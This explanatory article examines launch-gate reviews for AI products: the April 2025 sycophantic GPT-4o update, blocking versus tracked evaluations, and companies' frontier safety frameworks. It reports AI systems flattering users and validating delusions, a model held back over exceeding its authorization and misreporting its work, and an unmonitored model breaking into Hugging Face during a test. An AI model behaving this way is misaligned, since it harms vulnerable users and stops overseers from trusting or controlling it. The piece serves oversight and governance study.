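# Launch-gate reviews for AI products: what to ask about metrics, persuasion, memory and vulnerable users

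## What is a launch gate, and what can it decide?

A launch gate is a review that an AI model, model update or product feature must pass before it reaches users. Reviewers read the test results and decide whether to release it, and on what terms. Product managers usually make the case for launching, and safety researchers, data scientists and lawyers check that case. A company whose chatbot talks to people in distress has good reason to add clinicians.

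Software companies held such reviews long before chatbots. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. Google sometimes carried out 70 such launches a week. A team of launch coordination engineers audited products beforehand and signed off on the launches they judged safe. To keep their checklist short, they required a justification for every question, ideally a past launch disaster. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval.

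Those engineers worried mainly about servers failing under load. AI companies have since added safety frameworks, which tie releases to tests for dangerous capabilities, and governments have published general guidance. NIST's *Manage*, part of a risk-management playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for a formal decision on whether an AI system's deployment "should proceed".

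### The five decisions

Reviewers can release the product as it stands or limit who gets it or what it does. For example, Google's engineers capped daily sign-ups through invitations, launched in one country at a time, and built features they could switch off separately. Reviewers can also delay a release by naming a problem and expecting the same candidate back once the team has fixed it, or they can refuse to release that candidate at all. They can also withdraw a product after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a flattering update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model.

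Delay and refusal are easy to confuse. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described it as a choice not to release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI cancelled a planned October debut and turned to the safety of future models. None of the three reports gives a condition for bringing this model back, so refusal seems the better word. The distinction also matters inside a company, because a delay needs a named fix, an owner and a retest.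 Without them, the team may resubmit the same model under more deadline pressure.

NIST classifies responses to risk differently, as mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Delaying a launch for repairs mitigates the risk, and refusing the launch avoids it. Releasing a product almost always means accepting some risk, which NIST calls residual risk and asks organisations to document. The release record should therefore list the known problems that the reviewers accepted.

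### The path of a chatbot update

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound warmer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps OpenAI followed for ChatGPT updates in spring 2025, which also serve as a general process for a change like this.

Before a launch review, engineers take a base model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies. They then score its answers to prompts with reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal may represent correctness, safety, or whether users liked the reply. Which signals engineers choose, and how they weight them, shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's engineers often tested many small adjustments separately and then merged them into one candidate. Reviewers therefore have to judge the merged model, because changes that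 look harmless separately may cause harm when combined.

The next step is offline evaluation, in which engineers test the model on stored or simulated conversations before any real user is involved. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in sessions they called "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss. Safety staff ran their own tests and, for the most capable models, added red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

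The candidate then went into an A/B test, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. An A/B test is already a limited release, because real people are talking to the model, so a review held only after the results arrive is too late for the first launch. OpenAI did run its safety checks before the test.

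If the numbers are good, the company begins a staged rollout, releasing the update to successively larger groups and checking the results before each enlargement. Google's engineers typically held a new feature at between 1 and 10 percent of users before going further, and their tools automatically reversed a server update that failed its checks. Automatic reversal is harder to set up for a chatbot. Software can detect a crashed server within minutes, but a chatbot that has become too agreeable keeps running normally, so the software can catch the problem only if someone has chosen a measure of the model's behaviour for it to monitor. Monitoring continues after the rollout reaches everyone, and the company has to keep the older version ready to restore.

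### Tests that can stop a release

Before a release, a company may run hundreds of tests, most of which cannot stop it. A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops the release until the team fixes the problem or a named person accepts the risk. A tracked evaluation is a test whose result staff record, but which cannot by itself stop a release. In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that its blocking evaluations mostly concerned direct harms by a malicious user. It said it was extending its tests of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but had used them more "to track overall progress" than to block launches.

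A test is a launch gate only if it can block the launch. Without that power it is a measurement, however good. Suppose the share of false medical answers rises from 4 to 7 percent between two versions, while users in the A/B test prefer the new one. If the team only tracks the medical test, nobody has to act on the result. It goes onto a chart next to several better-looking figures, and the people who want to launch can argue that the test is noisy or that the next version will fix the problem. If the test can block, the launch stops unless a particular person signs off on the extra errors.

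A company can have good reasons to leave a test in the tracked group. A new test may fail good models and pass bad ones until researchers have checked it against real outcomes, so a company that blocks on every unproven score will often block launches for poor reasons. Google also found that engineers sidestep a review process they consider too burdensome. But a blocking test doesn't have to produce a precise number. After the April 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good.

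A metric that can block a launch protects whatever it measures. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, gives an invented example in which an engineer improves a model that predicts which apps people will install. The install rate rises in a live experiment, but at the launch review somebody points out that daily active users have dropped by 5 percent, and the team decides not to launch. That may be a sensible decision for an app store, but at a company that makes a companion chatbot, the same rule would block a change that helped the heaviest users cut back.

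### Misuse, and harm to people who do nothing wrong

Reviewers may be looking for two different kinds of harm. One is misuse, where a malicious user wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon and reviewers check whether the model provides it. The other is harm that the product does to ordinary users who are using it as intended. For example, a lonely person might gradually stop calling friends, or a chatbot might agree with a user's growing delusion.

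Testing for misuse is difficult, but each piece of evidence is often a single exchange, in which a tester writes a dangerous request and reads the reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on reviews of the field and reported that most evaluations judge single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Tests that ran over several turns tended to assume a user with bad intentions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also argues that fixed tests on isolated outputs miss harms from sustained conversation. It proposes measuring what malicious tasks a person and an AI can accomplish together, which still leaves out the ordinary user.

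Harm to ordinary users is slow. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how someone who talks to an AI companion every day may change in mood and judgement over weeks or months, even though every reply passes a standard safety test. They note that a harmless behaviour can become harmful when repeated, as when a person comes to seek reassurance forty times a day. Troubling behaviour may also appear only late in a conversation. In one line of research, models claimed to have feelings or a relationship more often later in a conversation than in their opening replies. A week-long A/B test would end before most of this could show.

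The harm is also rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead a person to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways they might regret. The most common severe form, a potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

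An A/B test can miss an increase in rare, severe cases. Suppose each version handles 10,000 conversations, and the update raises the rate of severe cases from 1 to 1.5 per thousand. The reviewers would see about 10 cases on the old version and 15 on the new one, a gap that chance alone could easily produce, and they would see it only if somebody had classified the conversations. The overall satisfaction score would barely change. Even if all 15 people pressed thumbs-down, the score across 10,000 rated conversations would move by only 0.15 of a percentage point. Yet for a service with ten million conversations a day, the same increase would mean 5,000 additional severe cases daily.

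Harmed users may well press thumbs-up. Among conversations with user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than the baseline. OpenAI reported using the thumbs-up rate as one measure in an A/B test, so an update that produced more of these conversations could score better on that measure. The finding weakens the assumption that a harmed user will complain, although the researchers measured potential for harm in single transcripts, could rarely observe what people did afterwards, and acknowledge that some users may simply like to defer to a machine.

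Reading transcripts more carefully does not fully solve the problem, because the harm lies in the effect on the person. A classifier can label a reply as warm or manipulative, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the label does not show whether the user became dependent or changed a decision. Finding that out requires measuring people, which is too slow to repeat for every model when a team ships every few weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers first run an experiment with human participants to establish that a certain behaviour leads to a certain harm. Engineers can then test each new model for the behaviour alone, without repeating the experiment. This test runs offline and is fast enough for reviewers to use it to block a launch.

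### Model gates and feature gates

A gate on a model covers behaviour that every product built on the model will inherit. A gate on a feature covers one way people use that model, such as voice, a mode for teenagers, or memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. A feature can change the risk a good deal even when the model stays the same. With memory, for example, a chatbot can bring up fears that an anxious user described the night before. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that in some cases it had seen memory worsen sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at their expense, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

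Companies often review new models more heavily than other launches. OpenAI's account does provide for red teaming when a model introduces "risky new product surfaces", but somebody has to decide what counts as risky. That judgement can go wrong under criteria like Google's older ones. Google's engineers used an almost trivial checklist for low-risk launches, and their example of low risk was a feature that needed no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10 percent. A warmer default personality for a chatbot could meet both conditions. OpenAI concluded from its own experience that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

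The two gates also depend on each other. When a company replaces the model beneath an existing voice or teen mode, the feature's earlier approval was based on tests of a model that users no longer talk to, so those tests need to be rerun even though the feature itself hasn't changed. Separate gates also let reviewers hold back memory for some users and still release the better model, if engineers can switch features off independently.

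### What an existing checklist asks

Teams without a safety department often start from a published checklist. One of the more careful ones comes from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute. *Principles in Action* (Chong and Chatrath, 2025) presents it as help for entrepreneurs, product managers and designers, many of whom lack in-house expertise in responsible AI. The deployment worksheet in the institute's *Principles in Action Playbook* covers much of the path above, starting with volunteer testers and then expanding in controlled batches.

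The worksheets cover engagement in much less detail. Engagement metrics measure how much people use a product, such as by session length or return rate. In the post-launch worksheet, the Vector Institute asks "Are you tracking user engagement?" and then asks where users drop off, when they accept a recommendation, and whether bad actors are abusing the product. No item covers whether the engagement is good for the user. In the testing worksheet, the Vector Institute suggests time on the site and frequency of return visits as proxies for user happiness.

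*Principles in Action*, the longer Vector Institute playbook behind the worksheets, argues that because well-being is "incredibly hard to measure", teams should use indirect indicators: a happy user will stay longer, and a satisfied one will come back tomorrow. The passage closely follows Zinkevich's guide, which the playbook lists among its sources, but it omits Zinkevich's sentence saying that where well-being is concerned, human judgement has to connect the measured objective to the nature of the product.

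Even if happy users do stay longer, a long stay doesn't show that a user is happy. The user may be lonely or unable to stop. Time spent was perhaps a reliable enough sign of happiness for the link rankings and app recommendations Zinkevich wrote about, but it is much less reliable for a chatbot that people turn to for comfort at night.

In its playbook, the Vector Institute tells teams to track counter metrics alongside the main one, compare results across groups of users, and decide in advance what happens when a measure falls below a threshold. A team whose main metric is time on site could use this advice to add a guardrail metric, a measure of harm that must not worsen however much the main metric improves. But the worksheets include no guardrail metric for dependence or distress, so a team could fill in every box and launch a companion chatbot without discussing either.

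## How did a sycophantic ChatGPT update pass its review in April 2025?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Four former US government technologists collected examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour ChatGPT was insisting they were a messenger from God.

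Two accounts explain how the update passed review. OpenAI published its post-mortem on 2 May 2025. That November, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added much of the internal story in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### Several improvements, merged into one model

The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been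 holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose engineers score each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for approval. A frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If only quality counts, the frank reply scores higher. One change then gives approval 15 percent of the weight, and the frank reply still scores higher, by 0.74 to about 0.65. A second change gives approval another 15 percent. The flattering reply now scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training begins to push the model towards flattery, although neither change would have done so alone. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and memory and fresher data probably acted less directly than the changes in this example.

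According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded after the launch that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

OpenAI tested the merged model before launch, but none of its tests could show whether the merger had made the model more sycophantic. Reviewers of a merged update should therefore ask which behaviours each change might encourage, and whether anyone has measured those behaviours in the final model. If the result is bad, engineers can remove one change at a time to find the cause.

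### What the checks showed

Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried these on some users in an A/B test. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate mattered a lot because it had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, who oversaw the update.

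| Check | Result for HH | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not over personality or general behaviour |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse | Among the best candidates | Yes |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Not published | Rarely, as OpenAI mostly used them to track progress |
| Hands-on "vibe checks" | Some testers thought the model felt off | No |
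| A/B test | Users preferred HH and returned more often | OpenAI did not say, but the good result carried the launch |

The table has no row for sycophancy because OpenAI had no deployment test for it. Safety staff also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer those acceptably and still praise every business plan. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects a user's manner or views back at them, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

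The risk was well known. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and the Georgetown paper identifies two public datasets that OpenAI could have used. It is less certain that either dataset would have caught HH's mix of flattery and emotional validation.

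Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should have had sycophancy tests, but asked what they would have shown. That depends partly on the baseline. Reviewers usually compare a new version with the one already in use, and if that one is also too flattering, a bad update may look only slightly worse. A test for a known risk therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison. Reviewers can find missing tests by going through the company's rules for model behaviour and asking, for each one, which test would fail if the model broke it.

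### The warning and the decision to launch

HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning. In its account, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI could mean that nobody had asked testers to look for sycophancy, and they might still have noticed it. But if the team had a channel about the problem, it had identified the fault more precisely than OpenAI's account implies.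 The Times relied on employees' recollections, and OpenAI had some interest in making the warning sound vague. The messages would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Times has published them.

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Framed this way, the decision set the testers' concerns against the test results, and the testers had no numbers to support them. The reviewers could instead have asked whether the tests could detect what the testers had described. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and a trial that measured what users liked would tend to favour a flattering model. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to judge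 it, so the evidence was partly circular.

OpenAI had some reason to hesitate before siding with the testers. People who know a product well often dislike changes to its style, and a company that let any uneasy tester block a release would ship very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while the testers collected the replies that bothered them and engineers turned these into a rough test. HH flattered users so heavily that a few dozen prompts might have been enough to reveal the problem.

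A company can make it a rule that when experienced testers' judgments conflict with the metrics, the launch waits until someone has checked whether the metrics cover the testers' complaint. The rule also needs to name the person who makes the final decision. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief still asked who had authorised the update and what score it had needed to pass. OpenAI's post-mortem answers neither question.

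### Rollout and rollback, 24 to 29 April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Staff then spent two days watching early usage and feedback, but everyone already had the update, so the monitoring could no longer limit how many people received it. A staged rollout protects users only if each stage lasts long enough for problems to appear, and this one took about a day from first stage to last. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

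Users noticed the flattery at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI was less likely to notice the more serious conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

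By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. This quickly made the model less sycophantic. They started the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours over it to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday 29 April OpenAI publicly confirmed that it had restored an earlier version.

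That earlier version, which staff called GG and OpenAI had released in late March, was sycophantic too. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes Altman's admission that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers GG as well as HH. OpenAI told users that the restored version had "more balanced behavior". That may well have been true compared with HH, but it did not make GG safe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

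There were earlier signs that the problem was not confined to HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. But GG caused no public outcry on the scale of HH's, and it stayed in use for about a month before HH replaced it. Public complaints are evidently a poor way to detect milder sycophancy, which may do more harm because people take it for sincerity.

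After the rollback, OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt, although it later wrote that such changes affect a model's replies less than further training does. GPT-4o remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Some of these cases led to lawsuits over deaths, but the Times did not link each case to a particular version.

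Before a launch, reviewers should therefore name the version they would restore and run the current tests on it. If OpenAI had written a sycophancy test that weekend and run it on GG, it could have made an informed choice between keeping the gains in maths and going back to an older model. Engineers can also prepare a fallback in advance that keeps most of an update's gains but leaves out its riskiest change, though this takes extra training.

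### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

In its post-mortem OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
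- let volunteers try some models in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates, and describe their known limitations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025 with GPT-4o's successor, reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had tested both models on fixed messages resembling real conversations. It also sampled replies to real users in early A/B tests, and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69 percent in replies to free users and 75 percent in replies to paying users. This was an improvement on the April trials because OpenAI was now measuring the harm as well as what users liked.

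The result warrants caution because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a model already known for flattery and did not state a score at which it would have stopped the launch. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is sensible, but the model may learn to score well without becoming equally frank elsewhere, so reviewers also need a test that engineers have kept out of training.

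OpenAI took longer to add tests for emotional reliance. It acknowledged in May 2025 that its launch process did not include them, and it released GPT-5 without them in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports new tests of the mid-August version of the default model. In those tests, 51 percent of replies met the policy on emotional reliance, and 27 percent met the policy on delusions, psychosis and mania. For an updated model released on 3 October, the figures were 98 and 93 percent. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so the low scores do not describe ordinary conversations. They do suggest that such tests would have given reviewers many problems to discuss in August.

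OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the company was running longer simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card's safety section has no separate sycophancy score, and neither does the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can no longer use these cards to track it over time.

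It is harder to tell whether behaviour can now block a launch. In August 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an updated model for paying ChatGPT users, in simulated conversations about self-harm. It found that 90.1 percent of replies met its policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7 percent for the previous model. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online tests and would investigate the disparity after launch. It had made a similar promise about GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

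OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for launching HH, because the online tests looked for harmful replies and the simulated users were designed to be difficult. But OpenAI again let favourable results from real users outweigh a warning from another source, and a short online test can miss severe cases because they are rare. When it discussed the result, OpenAI did not say how large a drop would be acceptable or who had accepted this one.

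OpenAI has blocked releases over other kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new evaluations of alignment, meaning roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. Astra models must pass these before staff can use the models widely as coding agents. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of how the model reported its work to users, a concern close to the promise about deception. There is no public evidence that a poor score for sycophancy or emotional reliance has stopped a launch.

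OpenAI has largely kept its promise to communicate. It now publishes system cards for some incremental updates, including their regressions. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes release notes from October 2026 that announced shorter replies and less "excessively flattering language" for free users. OpenAI was therefore still correcting the fault eighteen months after HH. In August 2026 it introduced teenage-safety tests that check models against part of the Model Spec. There is no public evidence of how often OpenAI has used an alpha phase, or that hands-on testers' concerns have ever overridden good metrics in a launch decision.

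Outsiders have been able to check OpenAI's models more easily than its review process. In July 2025 Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, cites researchers from City University of New York and King's College London who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Better training could account for these gains, so they do not show whether OpenAI's reviewers would now stop another update like HH.

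## How do AI companies decide what to release, and who can say no?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person he appoints decides whether to release a frontier model (one of the company's most capable). Safety staff advise him, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have also given this decision to senior executives, while Google has not said publicly who makes it.

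All five companies have published frameworks for reviewing frontier models, and all test whether a model can help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. An update that makes a chatbot warmer or more flattering usually falls outside these frameworks. It goes through a product review instead, and companies publish much less about how those reviews work.

The table compares the rules for frontier models and also covers Microsoft's wider product review. The rows for Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft show their 2025 rules, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

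| Company | What triggers a review | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Can harm to ordinary users block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a large change in capability or access | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | OpenAI promised this in May 2025 but has published no pass mark |
| Google | A new frontier model, or a much more capable update | Internal and outside experts, as needed | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Not under this framework |
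| Anthropic | A model notably more capable than the last one assessed | Internal safety teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated, but the board learns of the decision before release | Not under this policy |
| Meta | A new frontier model | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not stated | Not under this framework |
| Microsoft | A frontier model with signs of dangerous capability, or a sensitive use of any AI | Responsible AI staff | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated | Yes, through sensitive-use review |

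### Google's review in five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory. A review begins with risk identification, in which staff work out how a model could cause severe harm. Google currently looks at weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. For each area, staff describe specific scenarios and set a critical capability level, the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Unlike a tracked evaluation, a tracked level can hold up a release.

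Staff then assess the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. They test a new frontier model against the capability levels before its first release outside the company. They also set alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level, because models may improve between full assessments.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. An update like HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, would probably not require a new full assessment, because it changed how the model treated people without giving it a dangerous new skill.

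If a model comes close to a critical level, staff plan mitigations. Some protect the model from theft. Others limit what people can do with it, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use or verifying its users' identities.

Staff then estimate the remaining risk by attacking these safeguards and working through how a real attacker might get past them. For a model at a critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the release is safe enough.

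In the last step, risk acceptance, Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model has reached none of the levels. If it has reached one, the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable, considering how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often similar misuse has happened. Google acknowledges that this judgment will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

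### Should a rival's model count?

Google may also consider what rival models already allow. Suppose a new model could help a moderately skilled attacker break into company networks, and its safeguards stop most but not all attempts. If a competitor's public model offers the same help with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk, because the attacker would use the competitor's model instead.

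This is reasonable for a single release, since holding the model back would protect almost nobody. But across an industry, it lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows a similar adjustment only if OpenAI confirms that the rival's model is that dangerous, judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google attaches no comparable conditions to its acceptance step.

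The argument that competitors already offer the same feature also works less well for harm to ordinary users. An attacker looks for the model with the weakest safeguards, but a lonely person using ChatGPT is not searching for the chatbot most likely to make them dependent. A worse companion app elsewhere therefore does little to reduce the harm from ChatGPT, and product reviewers should be wary of the argument.

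### What Google's framework leaves out

Google leaves less severe risks to its other "AI responsibility and safety practices", which may well stop a launch over self-harm or emotional reliance. But the framework has no threshold for either, so a model could pass all five steps and still be bad for someone in distress.

It is also unclear who could stop the launch. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating disagreements. A staff member at GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, welcomed the clearer process in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. These details matter most when a launch is contested, because a safety researcher who objects two days before a release needs to know whom to call and whether the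 company will hold the launch until they get an answer.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI is more explicit. Its framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to some updates and new features that could make a model much more dangerous or an earlier assessment out of date. Staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the company will limit the danger. If the automated results leave doubt, staff can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

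Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate then decides and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group has no veto. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without its participation, so that, in OpenAI's words, it cannot "filibuster". This arrangement makes some sense, because a committee that could delay indefinitely might block a release without having to justify itself, and one named executive is easier to hold responsible than a dozen advisers. But the executive who hears the warning is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and chooses the advisers. The board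 is the main internal check, and it can act in time only if it learns of a serious disagreement before the launch.

In July 2026 OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, separate people within existing teams now handle biological and cyber risk, and no single team reviews all the risks together. Specialists placed inside product and research teams may spot problems earlier, but it is harder for any of them to notice when several moderate risks together should stop a launch. OpenAI slowed its next model, Astra, that August but did not say who had made the decision.

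### Why emotional harm rarely meets the thresholds

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A popular chatbot could in principle reach the threshold for deaths and injuries gradually. If it had 500 million users and contributed to a grave injury in one of every 100,000, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

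But severity is only one of five criteria. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dependence that develops over months is not immediate, and a company can usually reduce it by changing the model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a much lower figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the harm must come from a single incident, so it is unclear whether 50 deaths after separate conversations would count.

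OpenAI's system cards report scores for sycophancy, self-harm and emotional reliance, but OpenAI publishes no pass marks for them. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite a statistically significant drop in the model's score on its self-harm test. The company may have internal limits, but outsiders can't tell whether a score fell just short of them or passed comfortably. A product team can write down its limit before running a test, so that nobody sets it after seeing the score.

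OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's monitoring had not been running on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models, which requires about 20 percent extra computing.

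The same mistake can happen in a product review. If a team chooses its tests based on how risky it thinks a release is, and it underestimates the risk, it skips the tests that would have exposed the error. Teams should run a few quick tests on every release, including releases that everyone considers minor.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic publishes its overall assessment of the danger. The GovAI critique credits Anthropic for the reports and for committing to seek outside review of them under certain conditions.

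Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rivals' behaviour can therefore affect Anthropic's decisions too, even before it considers a release.

Anthropic's system cards have included tests of sycophancy and of conversations about self-harm. But the company's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks, so a poor result on these tests would not breach it. As at OpenAI, any decision to hold back a model over such a result would have to be made elsewhere in the company's process.

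### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

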